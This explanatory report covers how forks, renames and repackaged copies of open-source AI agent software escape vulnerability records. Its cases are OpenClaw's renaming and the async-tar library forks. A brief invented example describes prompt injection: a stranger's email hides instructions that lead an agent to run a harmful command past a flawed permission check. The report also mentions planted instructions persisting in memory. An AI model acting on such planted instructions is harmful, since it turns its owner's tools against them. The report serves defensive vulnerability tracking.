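# Tracking forks, renames and derivatives of agent software for incident reporting and recall

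## What must be tracked when agent software is copied or changed

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Many agent programs are open source, so anyone may copy the code, alter it and publish the result under another name. When someone finds a fault in one of these programs, the people who run copies need the repair too, but they may not know they are running a copy. Reaching them requires finding out which other installations have the fault.

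*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) traced security flaws in ordinary software through forks, which are copies of a project's source code that other people develop separately. Starting from 7,162 public code repositories with known flaws, it found 2.2 million forks with apparently flawed revisions of their own. In about 1.7 million of these, the latest revision still seemed to lack the repair. The total overstates the danger, since many forks are probably personal copies that nobody else uses. Only 1,364 had more than 100 stars (bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) and more than ten forks of their own. Agents are harder to trace than ordinary software because much of what determines how they behave lies outside their source code.

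### The parts of an agent

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code, configuration and control logic that is not the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word in much the same way and notes that there is no single accepted definition. The harness is too broad a unit for tracing a fault, because its contents come from different people and change at different times. It is more useful to track five parts separately: the model, the agent framework, the tools and add-ons, the settings, and the stored memory.

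The agent framework is the software around the model that holds its instructions and memory, calls its tools and sets its permissions. It is the easiest part to trace because it usually comes as a package with a version number. But agents that revise their own prompts, tools, memory and code, like those *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) deals with, can become different from the released version without any change to that number.

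The model often runs on its maker's servers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model weights among the components whose behaviour a version number cannot fully describe. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can at least compute a fingerprint of the file, but a closed model leaves users no file to examine, so the survey proposes a certificate in which the provider ties the model to a versioned address. One installation may also use several models. The agent-building toolkit described in *HarnessX* (2026) has a setting for which model serves in each role and what to fall back on.

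Tools and add-ons often belong to third parties, who can change them at any time. Some agents reach their tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools over a common protocol. The survey warns that such a server can insert new instructions while the agent is running. An outside service can also change its interface, so that the agent's remembered way of calling it stops working. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls tracking the versions of these interfaces essential "but rarely implemented".

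Settings include the standing instructions (the system prompt), the permissions and the list of actions the agent may take without asking. They aren't part of any software package, so a package version doesn't cover them. Stored memory differs between installations almost from the first day of use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), an editorial that draws on 23 experts, advises investigators to record memory by version number where one exists, and in full where none exists or where the agent can write to it. Updating the framework may not complete a repair, because an instruction that an attacker has planted in memory can remain after the update.

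### One fault, six changes

This section uses an invented example to distinguish the cases. Mailhand is an open-source agent that reads its owner's email, files the attachments and pays invoices. It may run harmless commands on the owner's computer without asking, but must ask before running any other. In version 1.4, the permission check examines only the first command on a line. A stranger can send an email with hidden instructions. If the model follows them and writes a line that starts with a harmless command and continues with a harmful one, the framework runs the whole line. Version 1.5 fixes the check.

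An accounting firm copied Mailhand's source code at version 1.4 and has since developed it as Ledgerhand, which makes Ledgerhand a *fork*. The copy included the faulty check, and Ledgerhand won't get the repair made upstream, in the original project, until someone at the firm copies it over. This can take a long time. PANDA, a program analysis tool, began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and developed separately for over a decade. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that it still lacked QEMU's repair for a serious flaw catalogued in 2019.

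Suppose Mailhand's developers change the project's name to Postwright and keep developing the same code. The *rename* doesn't fix the fault, but someone running Mailhand 1.4 who reads a warning about "Postwright before 1.5" has no reason to think it applies to them. OpenClaw, a real open-source agent, has gone by six names.

A reseller takes Mailhand 1.4, adds an installer, some add-ons and a subscription to a model, and sells the bundle as Brindle 7.0. This *repackaged edition* still has the faulty check, but its version number looks newer than that of the repaired Mailhand. Another company runs Mailhand 1.4 on its own servers as a *hosted service*, which customers use through a web page. The company can repair the check for all customers at once, but they have no program file to inspect and must rely on the company's statement that it made the repair.

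A programmer who likes Mailhand but not its programming language uses the documentation to write the same program in another language. This *rewrite* shares no source code with the original, so comparing their code will find no match. The rewrite has the fault if the documentation says the check looks at the first command and the programmer implemented it that way. Someone has to read or test the new program to find out whether it has the fault.

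Lastly, an owner keeps Mailhand 1.4 but connects it to a different model. This *model swap* leaves the faulty check in place because, as *HarnessX* describes it, two agents with the same configuration and different models run the same steps and differ only in the model's responses. The new model may be more or less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email, but one trial can't establish this because the same agent behaves differently from run to run. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes measuring this ordinary variation with repeated runs and counting only a larger difference as a change in the agent. If the fault had been in the old model instead, the swap would have removed it from this owner's agent, but every other program connected to the old model would be suspect.

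A derivative is a product built from another product, such as a fork, a repackaged edition, a hosted service or a rewrite. Renaming a product or swapping its model does not create a new product, but either change can cause errors in a search.

### Faults, events and the records of them

The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which numbers publicly known vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Mailhand's check is a vulnerability even if nobody attacks it. An AI incident is an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition cited by Pustozerova and colleagues. If a stranger's email empties the owner's bank account,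 that is an incident. If the bank stops the payment in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Many incidents involve no vulnerability. Mailhand might misread an invoice and pay ten times the sum without being attacked. Even an attack need not involve a defective component. Pustozerova and colleagues describe vulnerabilities that arise only from the interaction of components that each perform as expected. Under the CVE rules, an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes should not. An owner who switches off Mailhand's check and then loses money has had an incident, but it will probably not get a CVE record.

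A *CVE record* exists so that everyone who discusses a vulnerability knows they mean the same one. It has to name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, and one is enough, so Mailhand's record could omit Ledgerhand and Brindle and still meet the rules. Nothing in the rules on notification obliges the organisation that assigns the number to go looking for forks. Where it does know of them, products that are vulnerable because they share code must come under a single number. Products that share no code should get different numbers, and so should products about which nobody is sure. Ledgerhand would thus come under Mailhand's number and the rewrite would normally get its own, although the same trick works on both. (There is an exception for a design that nobody can implement securely, which gets one number for all its implementations.)

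A *security advisory* is for the people who run the software. It describes the vulnerability, the affected package and versions, and the fix. Suppliers that assign their own CVE numbers must publish this information where anyone can read it without a login, but users have to check for it themselves. An *incident record* is a database entry about an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, kept so that others can learn from it.

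A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners abroad, compares it to a list of ingredients. When a component proves vulnerable, an organisation can search its SBOMs for it. CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them if the component is not listed. That conclusion is wrong if a developer pasted in the vulnerable code without listing it, so CISA recommends tracking pasted code as if it were a local fork. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes its own list, rates ordinary SBOMs at zero for their coverage of an agent's prompts and of how its memory persists.

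A *recall* means identifying a defective product's affected population (all the installations or items to which the finding of a defect applies), notifying the holders, and repairing or withdrawing the product. The records can help with these steps, but none of them is itself a recall.

### Names and hashes

Software identifiers can be name-based, meaning that somebody assigns them, as with a package name, or content-based, meaning that anybody can compute them from the file itself. A content-based identifier is usually a hash, a short string that a fixed procedure derives from the file's bytes. CISA's *Software Identification Ecosystem Option Analysis* (2023) calls the two types "defined" and "inherent" identifiers and finds that no existing scheme does everything that tracking requires.

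Names are easy for people to use, and one name can cover many releases, as "Mailhand before 1.5" does. But they are unreliable identifiers when software is renamed. NTIA's *Software Identification Challenges and Guidance* (2021), a paper from a working group convened by a US telecommunications agency, gives the example of a Java component that one supplier lists under com.sun.java and another under com.oracle.java, depending on when each began keeping records. NTIA advises treating two identifiers as different components when it is unclear whether they refer to the same one. This is sensible for an inventory but a poor rule for a recall, because the search misses renamed copies.

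Renaming a package doesn't change a file's hash as long as the file stays the same. But changing even one byte of the file changes the hash, and a thorough rename changes many bytes, since a program's name tends to occur throughout its code. CISA describes another difficulty, with programs that consist of many files. If the hash covers only the launcher, the file that starts the program, several versions may share one hash because the launcher often stays the same between releases. If the hash covers everything, files specific to each installation must be excluded or no two installations will match. An agent's settings and memory are files of this kind.

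Git, which most developers use to store their code's history, has the same limitation. It identifies each saved revision, or commit, by a hash. PANDA's early commits match QEMU's, but every commit that PANDA's developers made after the split has its own hash, so a database that covers only QEMU's history contains none of them. Lefeuvre and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing flaws through an archive of more than five billion commits. They started at the commit that introduced a flaw and followed all its descendants in every fork. They marked a commit as repaired if it was the repair itself or had a repaired parent, and treated the rest as suspect. Of the suspect commits, 54.3% existed only in forks.

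One of the researchers read the code for 195 suspected pairs of fork and vulnerability and found that in 60 of them the fork already had an equivalent repair. The other 135, or 69%, lacked one. That share would have been 41% without an extra step to recognise repairs that developers had copied across without leaving a note. A missing repair does not prove that an attack would succeed, and the researchers did not test for that. Their method needs a public history, so it could find Ledgerhand only if the accounting firm had published its code with the history intact. It would miss the rewrite and the hosted service, and it would also miss Brindle if the reseller ships only the finished program.

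Neither a name nor a hash shows by itself that two programs share a fault. Mailhand 1.4 and Mailhand 1.5 have the same name, but only one is faulty. Ledgerhand's files have different hashes from Mailhand's but contain the same faulty check. Even when two files are identical, the harm they can do depends on the settings and tools around them. Someone has to establish the link between programs by reading code, tracing history or testing, and then record it where others will find it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has made a voluntary proposal to record such links in an AI system's SBOM, which should state when one component is largely derived from another and have room for alternate names.

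### Four questions for every case

How far a case got, from the discovery of a fault towards a recall, depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What identified the affected copies?
2. Who linked them to one another?
3. Who received a warning?
4. Who could confirm the remedy?

In the fork study, outside researchers identified and linked the copies through their shared history. They wrote to the maintainers of forks that lacked a repair, leaving out forks marked as deprecated or not for use. They received thirteen responses, nine confirming the vulnerability and four rejecting it. Most came from maintainers who acknowledged the problem but lacked the resources to fix it. The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones made their repairs within days. However, a repair in Sony's repository reaches a phone only when somebody installs a version that includes it, and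 a maintainer's reply cannot show whether anybody did.

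## OpenClaw: one program under six names

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. According to Drew's *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters*, it can write code, edit files and browse the web on a user's behalf. OpenClaw's README describes a central program, the Gateway, that connects the AI model to the tools and the chat apps. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By mid-February 2026 it had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, according to Simon Willison (2026).

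### From Warelay to OpenClaw

The README's first line gives the project's name, and Git keeps every earlier version of the file. In May, Willison (2026) used a script to extract each change to that line and found six names.

| First used | Name | Description in the README |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | WhatsApp relay |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | WhatsApp gateway for AI agents; from 19 December, personal AI assistant |
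| 4 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT | Personal AI assistant |
| 10 January 2026 | Clawdbot | Personal AI assistant |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | Personal AI assistant |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | Personal AI assistant |

CLAWDBOT and Clawdbot differ only in capitalization. The list also omits Clawd, the name Steinberger uses for the early project in OpenClaw's announcement of its final name.

The README also doesn't show the name users had to type to install the program. They installed it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, where release 0.1.1 was named "warelay". But NewReleases' *github clawdbot/clawdbot v0.1.1*, a page from a service that announces new versions, lists that release under clawdbot. The project's GitHub address had since changed, and the old releases moved with it. The npm names matter most for tracing a fault, because vulnerability databases mostly record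 those.

Steinberger gave up "Clawd", a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, after the company's legal team "politely asked us to reconsider", though Drew's account describes "legal threats". Steinberger and the project's users picked Moltbot in a chat session at five in the morning, and the name lasted about 56 hours. More preparation went into the change to OpenClaw, including a trademark search, new domains and code to migrate existing installations.

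### Imitators

When Steinberger renamed the project's GitHub and X accounts for the switch to Moltbot, strangers who had been watching took the old account names within seconds, according to Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot's rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026). Scammers also launched a cryptocurrency called $CLAWD, which reached a market value of US$16 million, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Steinberger had to say publicly that he would never issue a coin.

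Malwarebytes, a security company, found three imitation web domains and a copy of the source code under the name "clawbot", without the d. The imitation site named Steinberger as its author, advertised the real project's 61,500 stars and sent visitors to the copy. Malwarebytes' researcher read the copied code and found that it worked like the original, with nothing malicious in it. He concluded that someone was gathering users to send them a harmful update later. That is a guess about motives, and no such update had appeared when he published on 29 January. But the copy was a problem even if its owner meant no harm, because it predated the release that fixed the vulnerability described below. It presumably had the same flaw, and its users would get the fix only if the imitator passed it on.

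Someone else published an extension for the code editor VS Code under the name Moltbot. TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* reports that it did what it promised but also installed remote-access software. The extension contained none of the project's code. A search for "Moltbot" would have found the extension, which needed a different remedy, and missed the clone, which had the project's code under a slightly different name.

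### One flaw, two package names

In OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, a crafted link could make the browser control page send an attacker the secret token that gives control of the agent. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it on 30 January, about three hours after the name in the README changed to OpenClaw. The same version renamed the npm package from "clawdbot" to "openclaw", according to a copy of the release notes on Hugging Face. The fix therefore has a different package name from the vulnerable versions, which is hard to record in vulnerability databases because they normally describe a fix as a higher version of the same package.

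The official CVE record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) from MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE Program, names the product as OpenClaw and mentions both earlier names in its description, but its machine-readable package address is npm's clawdbot. GitHub's security advisory lists only clawdbot. GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), a copy in a European vulnerability database, gives 2026.1.28 as the last affected version and 2026.1.29 as the fixed one. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), in a vulnerability database for open-source software, repeats this entry, as does GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), which tells clawdbot users to upgrade to 2026.1.29 or above.

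No such version seems to have existed. Snyk's *clawdbot*, the security company's profile of the package, still showed no release after 25 January about four months later. Snyk's *clawdbot@2026.1.8* lists 2026.1.24-3 as the latest version. Sonatype (2026), another security company, lists 39 affected versions of clawdbot, including neither 2026.1.28 nor 2026.1.29. GitHub's advisory apparently uses the project's version numbers for a package that had stopped receiving releases.

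Snyk lists the vulnerability under both clawdbot and openclaw. The clawdbot entry marks every version as vulnerable and says the developers have fixed the problem in their source code but not yet published the fix. This is true of clawdbot but misleading about the program, because the fix had been available for months under the name openclaw. The openclaw entry, *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026), covers every version before 2026.1.29-beta.1. A second page from Sonatype (2026) shows only one such version, 0.0.1. Snyk's *openclaw* lists that version under a different licence from all later ones. It may be a placeholder that never contained the agent, in which case the openclaw entry matches no vulnerable copy.

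The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds standardised product names to CVE records. It uses "openclaw" as both vendor and product, and its titles include "previously Clawdbot", which helps human readers. GCVE's *OpenClaw (previously Clawdbot) 2026.3.12 for Node.js* has a table that converts these product names into package addresses, but the table gives only openclaw, so a program that relies on it won't find an old clawdbot. NVD's *OpenClaw (previously Clawdbot) 2026.1.141 for Node.js* (2026) contains a smaller error. The npm registry has no version 2026.1.141, but it does have 2026.1.14-1, so the hyphen was probably dropped. Because 141 is greater than 29, a tool that compares the numbers would take this old version for one released after the repair.

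Nobody appears to have corrected the package name. In GCVE (2026), which includes an exploitation forecast dated 11 October 2026, the CVE record still names the package as clawdbot and shows no update since 3 February. GitLab's upgrade advice was still online on 10 May.

The entry for a later flaw, in how OpenClaw unpacks archive files, is more careful but no more useful to users. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28452* (2026) lists 2026.1.24-3 as the last affected version of clawdbot and states that no solution is available yet. The same page links to the code changes and to OpenClaw 2026.2.14, so a solution evidently existed under the new name. The version range also has a gap. In npm's ordering, a hyphen after the version number marks a pre-release, so 2026.1.24-3 ranks below 2026.1.24, although the developers apparently meant it as a later correction. A scanner that follows the ordering strictly would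 flag 2026.1.24-3 but miss 2026.1.24.

Some flaws also have more than one entry. GitHub withdrew a second advisory for CVE-2026-25253 as a duplicate. GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) includes the withdrawal notice, but on 20 May the page still listed affected versions and advised users to install the missing 2026.1.29. GitLab also lists the archive flaw twice. Its *GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj* (2026) repeats the flaw under GitHub's number, with a severity of 6.5 instead of 5.5. Duplicates continued after the confusion of the first week. DevGuard's *GHSA-ffhm-8fwq-7q27* (2026) shows another withdrawn duplicate, for an OpenClaw flaw published in June. A tool that ignores withdrawal notices will count such flaws twice.

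### What a scanner reports

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages on a computer and looks up each name and version in a database. Suppose a company scans three computers for CVE-2026-25253. One has an old version of clawdbot, and another has an early test release of openclaw. The third has Deskclaw, a hypothetical private fork of clawdbot 2026.1.24 that the company renamed and numbered 1.0.0.

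| Installed package | Result with GitHub's advisory | Result with Snyk's entries | Is the flaw present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clawdbot 2026.1.24-3 | Vulnerable, upgrade to 2026.1.29 | Vulnerable, no published repair | Yes |
| openclaw 2026.1.29-beta.1 | Nothing | Nothing | Databases disagree |
| deskclaw 1.0.0 | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The warning about the old clawdbot is correct, but the owner can't follow the advice to update it to "2026.1.29 or above". npm returns an error for clawdbot 2026.1.29, and its update command looks only for newer versions under the same name. The owner has to find out that the program is now called openclaw and install that instead. Someone searching for a newer clawdbot may find *@nirholas/clawdbot*, a package from another publisher listed on Ecosyste.ms. Its version number, 2026.2.1, meets the requirement. The package may be harmless, but a user can't tell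 from its name or version number whether it contains the repair.

The scanner finds nothing for the test release in either database, but for different reasons. GitHub's advisory doesn't mention openclaw, so it would produce no warning for any version of it. Snyk covers openclaw but lists the first beta as fixed. NVD's entry, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), covers all openclaw versions below 2026.1.29. npm's ordering ranks a beta below the finished release, so a scanner that applied it to NVD's range would flag this one. Someone would have to check the beta's code to find out whether it is vulnerable.

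Deskclaw has the flaw but triggers no warning. No public database could list it, because nobody outside the company knows it exists. If the company had kept the name clawdbot and numbered its fork 1.0.0, the scanner would have reported the fork, because 1 is less than 2026. It would also have kept reporting the fork after the company fixed the code.

A public fork is in much the same position. Its developers publish a Chinese edition as "clawdbot-cn", and they write in their README, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *clawdbot-cn*, that they build on clawdbot and regularly bring in its changes. The latest version listed there is 2026.1.24-cn.2, which, judging by its number, comes from code written before the repair. The flaw is probably still there unless the developers copied the repair across separately, yet Snyk's *clawdbot-cn@2026.1.25* reports no known direct vulnerabilities in the package. A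 scanner that requires an exact match can't connect the fork to the original, though a person could easily guess the connection because the fork's name contains "clawdbot" and its version number contains the date of the original.

### Redirects, notices and aliases

GitHub automatically redirects visitors when a project changes its address, and ClawDocs' *Migration Guide*, an unofficial manual, notes that it did so here. Old links keep working, and copies of the source code can still fetch updates from the old address. But the redirect ends if someone else creates a project at that address, so losing control of an old account name is dangerous. The redirect also has no effect on npm or other places that offer the program, such as the Arch User Repository, where Arch Linux users share installation recipes. Someone uploaded the Arch User Repository's *clawdbot 2026.1.24.3-1* (2026) about five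 hours after the README changed to Moltbot. The recipe has no maintainer and has not been updated since that day, so it still offers the flawed version, though its link to the project may still work.

A deprecation notice is a message that a developer attaches to an old package. Socket's *clawdbot-ringcentral* shows one for an OpenClaw add-on that was renamed openclaw-ringcentral, with an instruction to install the new package. npm displays these notices during installation, so someone who installed the add-on earlier and hasn't touched it since won't see one. The notice gives the new name only in an ordinary sentence, which is clear to a reader but which a scanner can't reliably follow. An impostor could also write the same sentence, which was a real concern in the week of the fake Moltbot sites.

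OpenClaw's developers had a better option. A copy of their source code on Hugging Face includes a small package called "moltbot" that only passes commands on to openclaw. Installing such a package also installs openclaw. If the developers had published a final version of clawdbot built this way, numbered 2026.1.29, the advice in GitHub's advisory would have worked. According to ClawDocs, the old commands remain as aliases in the new program. This spares users from rewriting their scripts, but the command a user types no longer shows which package is installed.

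Some Linux distributions handle renames in the package itself, but npm has no equivalent. *Bug 2467057* (Rix, 2026) is a request for Fedora to accept an OpenClaw package. The reviewer's checklist required renamed packages to carry proper "Obsoletes" and "Provides" entries. "Obsoletes" causes the update program to replace the old package with the new one, and "Provides" lets software that depends on the old name accept the new package. An ordinary system update then moves the user to the renamed package. The reviewer marked the rule as not applicable because the OpenClaw package was new to Fedora.

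The "aliases" field in GitHub's advisory lists other identifiers for the same vulnerability, in this case CVE-2026-25253. Tools can use it to recognise that two entries describe one flaw, but it doesn't connect clawdbot with openclaw. GitHub could add openclaw to the list of affected packages, but each entry there can only give a fixed version of its own package. The format has no field for recording that the fix for clawdbot is a package called openclaw, so GitHub would have to put this in the advisory's text, which relies on a person reading it.

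Some warnings did connect the names. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), posted on 4 February, introduced the program as OpenClaw, formerly Moltbot and Clawdbot, so anyone at the university who had installed it in January could recognise it. It is unclear whether the owners of old copies acted on such warnings. Snyk gives an average of 13,978 downloads a week for clawdbot and about 1.6 million for openclaw. These figures don't show how many vulnerable copies remain, because the averages cover up to twelve months, one person may download a package many times, and a downloaded program may no longer be running.

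## Forks that missed a fix: async-tar and VS Code

A scanner can warn a fork's users about a flaw only if somebody has listed the fork as vulnerable. The organisations that assign CVE numbers are responsible for much of this listing. The CVE Program requires products with the same faulty code to share a number. This is rule 4.2.13 in edition 4.2.0 of the program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, and the revision history lists no change to it since the 2024 edition.

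### One number and a list of products

With a shared number, readers can tell that a fix in one product and a warning about another concern the same flaw. But scanners search by package name, so the number helps a fork's users only if the record's list of affected products includes the fork. The rules call for listing products and versions only "to the degree necessary to uniquely identify the Vulnerability", which rarely requires more than one product.

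A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the organisation that assigns the number, can mark a product as "unknown" if it suspects a flaw there but has not investigated, and it may leave that status in place for good. So it could list every fork it had heard of without testing any.

Abandoned forks are in a worse position. Under a rule added in 2025, an abandoned fork must not get its own CVE ID for a flaw it shares with a supported product. The CVE program has a tag, "unsupported-when-assigned", for products that no longer receive fixes, but CNAs don't have to use it unless every product in the record is unsupported. Users of the fork may therefore not learn from the shared record that no fix is coming.

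The CNA that published a CVE record controls it, so a fork's developer can't add the fork directly. The CNA should update the record when important information changes and correct important errors, but it may weigh the effort of an update against its value. Anyone else can ask for a change and, if the CNA refuses, formally dispute the record's content. In urgent cases, an organisation higher in the CVE hierarchy may ask the program's secretariat to step in. The duties to pass on news of flaws run mostly upstream. A supplier that assigns CVE numbers and learns of a flaw in a component it uses must tell the component's supplier, if that supplier also assigns numbers. The rules contain no matching duty to tell the developers of forks.

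The NVD used to add product details to CVE records routinely. NIST, the US standards institute that runs it, once aimed to analyse every record but switched to a risk-based model in April 2026 because the number of new records had grown too fast. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. According to MeriTalk, users can still request an analysis of a record that NIST has not prioritised, and NIST will do it as resources allow. NIST moved records from before 1 March 2026 that it had not yet analysed into a category called "Not Scheduled". It now reanalyses a record that a CNA has changed only if the change materially affects its earlier analysis.

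The NVD still adds product data in late 2026, but only to some records. Even full coverage would not have solved the problem for forks because, according to Lefeuvre and colleagues, vulnerability databases track only the major, well-known forks.

### The async-tar family

CVE-2025-62518 is a flaw in async-tar and several of its forks, which are libraries (code that other programs call) for the Rust programming language. None of them is an agent or contains an AI model, but the case is useful because the forks are public and the company that found the flaw published an account of whom it told and who answered.

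The libraries read and write tar archives, which bundle many files into one. Each file in an archive has a header that gives the file's size, which a program uses to find the next header. Some files have two headers, an older kind called ustar and a newer kind called PAX, and the PAX size should take precedence. The flawed libraries used the ustar size instead. If that size was zero, they skipped nothing and read the file's contents as more headers, so an attacker can hide a second archive there. A security scanner that reads the archive correctly finds a harmless file, while the flawed library also unpacks the hidden files and may overwrite existing ones. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and describes how a malicious Python package could use it to run code on a developer's computer.

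The family has five libraries. The oldest is tar-rs, which async-tar's developers forked. Other developers forked async-tar as tokio-tar. Edera, which makes secure runtime environments, forked tokio-tar as krata-tokio-tar. The last in the line is astral-tokio-tar from Astral, the company behind the Python package manager uv. According to Edera, tar-rs reads the malicious archives correctly, so someone had to check each library rather than assume from its ancestry alone that it had the flaw.

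The most popular fork, tokio-tar, was also the one that nobody maintained. It had more than five million downloads from crates.io, the Rust package registry. For an earlier version of their paper, Lefeuvre and colleagues looked at the family on 30 October 2025 and found that tokio-tar's last release dated from July 2023. People had still downloaded it more than two million times in the previous 90 days, about ten times as often as Astral's maintained fork.

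### Sixty days of private warnings

Edera found the flaw on 21 August 2025. Usually the finder reports a flaw to one upstream project, and downstream users get the fix from there. Edera couldn't rely on this because the upstream projects seemed inactive, so it wrote patches itself and contacted each project separately. Neither async-tar nor tokio-tar had a public contact for security reports, and finding the right people took "social engineering and community sleuthing".

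On 22 August Edera notified the maintainers of all four affected libraries, the Rust Foundation and some programs that used the libraries, chosen by number of downloads. It set a 60-day embargo, until 21 October, to give them time to prepare. Astral and someone from tokio-tar replied the same day. The person from tokio-tar received the patch, but the library still had no fixed version when the embargo ended. The maintainer of async-tar replied on 2 September and wrote a separate patch because Edera's did not fit that library's design.

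The developers of programs further downstream were harder to reach. Of those Edera contacted, opa-wasm's developers answered that they did not use the faulty function, and Binstalk's planned to drop the library or move to Astral's fork. The others had not responded when Edera published its account. Edera also expected that there were downstream programs it didn't know about, and wrote that nobody could say in advance how many programs the flaw affected.

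A program can contain the library without being open to attack. Edera's own products included krata-tokio-tar but kept the vulnerable operations away from critical tasks. GitHub notes that the advisory for uv, the main program built on Astral's fork, rates the flaw as low severity because the Python packages that uv installs from source can run code by design. A search for the library would therefore also find programs that don't need urgent attention, and someone who knows each program has to decide which ones do.

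### What the databases recorded

The official record is the CVE Program's *astral-tokio-tar Vulnerable to PAX Header Desynchronization* (2025). GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, listed only "tokio-tar" from the vendor "astral-sh" as affected, in versions below 0.5.6, and the description mentions only Astral's fork. A day later, CISA added an assessment of how dangerous the flaw is but named no further products. heise online's *Vulnerability discovered in Rust library for tar archives* pointed out at the time that the entry refers to Astral's library, although async-tar and its other forks also have the flaw.

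The product name in the record is also ambiguous. Astral publishes its package as astral-tokio-tar but keeps the source code in a repository called tokio-tar, and GitHub used the repository's name. The abandoned package is also called tokio-tar, and its highest version is 0.3.1. A scanner that compared only the product name and version would flag the abandoned package because 0.3.1 is lower than 0.5.6. The warning would be correct by accident, but the advice to install 0.5.6 would be useless because the abandoned package has no such version. The same scanner would miss Astral's package because its name starts with "astral-".

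Other databases did better. RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust packages, has a separate advisory for the abandoned fork, *tokio-tar parses PAX extended headers incorrectly, allows file smuggling* (2025). It covers every version, gives the shared CVE number and explains that the libraries have a common ancestor. On its own website, RustSec lists "no patched versions" and recommends switching to an alternative such as astral-tokio-tar. As with the renamed OpenClaw, the remedy is a package with a different name, which the advisory can name only in its text. GitLab also lists the flaw under tokio-tar.

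Astral's fork has its own entry, RustSec's *astral-tokio-tar Vulnerable to PAX Header Desynchronization* (2025). The two RustSec advisories refer only to each other, so async-tar and krata-tokio-tar apparently have none in that database. Snyk published an advisory for async-tar, *Type Confusion Affecting async-tar package, versions* (2025), on the day the embargo ended. It says that no fixed version exists, but async-tar's maintainer released a new version the next day that presumably contains the fix.

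| Library | Repair by 30 October 2025 | In the CVE record? | In RustSec? |
|---|---|---|---|
| async-tar | Patch by the maintainer, new release on 22 October | No | Apparently not |
| tokio-tar | None | Only through the ambiguous name | Yes, with no repaired version |
| krata-tokio-tar | Patch published, but no new package | No | Apparently not |
| astral-tokio-tar | Version 0.5.6 | Yes | Yes |

Edera published a patch for krata-tokio-tar and then archived the project. When Lefeuvre and colleagues checked nine days later, its newest version on crates.io was still from September 2024. A developer who updated krata-tokio-tar in the normal way would not have received the patch.

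The researchers also wrote that common scanning tools, including OSV-Scanner, do not warn projects that depend on tokio-tar. OSV-Scanner now does, because the OSV database it relies on includes RustSec's advisory for the package. Somebody at RustSec wrote that advisory by hand as a second entry. The developers of two affected programs, wasmCloud and testcontainers, learned of the problem from individuals who contacted them.

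### A second flaw in the same family

A similar flaw turned up in 2026. A PAX header is supposed to describe the next file in the archive, but some libraries applied it to the next header of any kind. They could then read from the wrong position in the archive, and an attacker could again hide files from a scanner. This time the oldest library had the flaw too, according to GitHub's *tar has a PAX header desynchronization issue*.

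GitHub published its warning for Astral's fork, *astral-tokio-tar has a PAX Header Desynchronization issue* (2026), on 29 May. One passage in it says that version 0.6.2 fixes the flaw, but another tells users to install "0.6.1 or newer". A user who followed that instruction and chose 0.6.1 would still have a vulnerable version.

The warning for async-tar came 40 days later, in GitHub's *async-tar PAX extension-header desync enables tar entry/content smuggling* (2026). According to this advisory, the fix mirrors the one related projects had already adopted. In the meantime, anyone who had read the May advisory could have guessed that async-tar was worth attacking.

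The async-tar flaw has its own number, CVE-2026-53600, but Astral's advisory lists none. Whether the two flaws should share a CVE number depends on whether the developers copied the faulty lines from a common source, which the advisories don't specify. The similarity between the flaws doesn't prove copying, since GitHub's *node-tar applies PAX size override to intermediary GNU long-name/long-link headers* (2026) describes the same mistake in a library written in JavaScript.

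The async-tar record reached the NVD on 2 September, eight weeks after GitHub's advisory, according to OpenCVE's *async-tar PAX extension-header desync enables tar entry/content smuggling* (2026). Enginsight's *CVE-2026-53600*, a copy of the NVD entry from about the same time, shows its status as "Deferred". NIST had apparently put off analysing it, so anyone looking for affected products had to rely on what GitHub had written.

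### Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor and Windsurf are closed-source AI coding tools built on forks of VS Code, Microsoft's open-source code editor. VS Code includes Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome, so a flaw in Chromium can reach both forks through VS Code.

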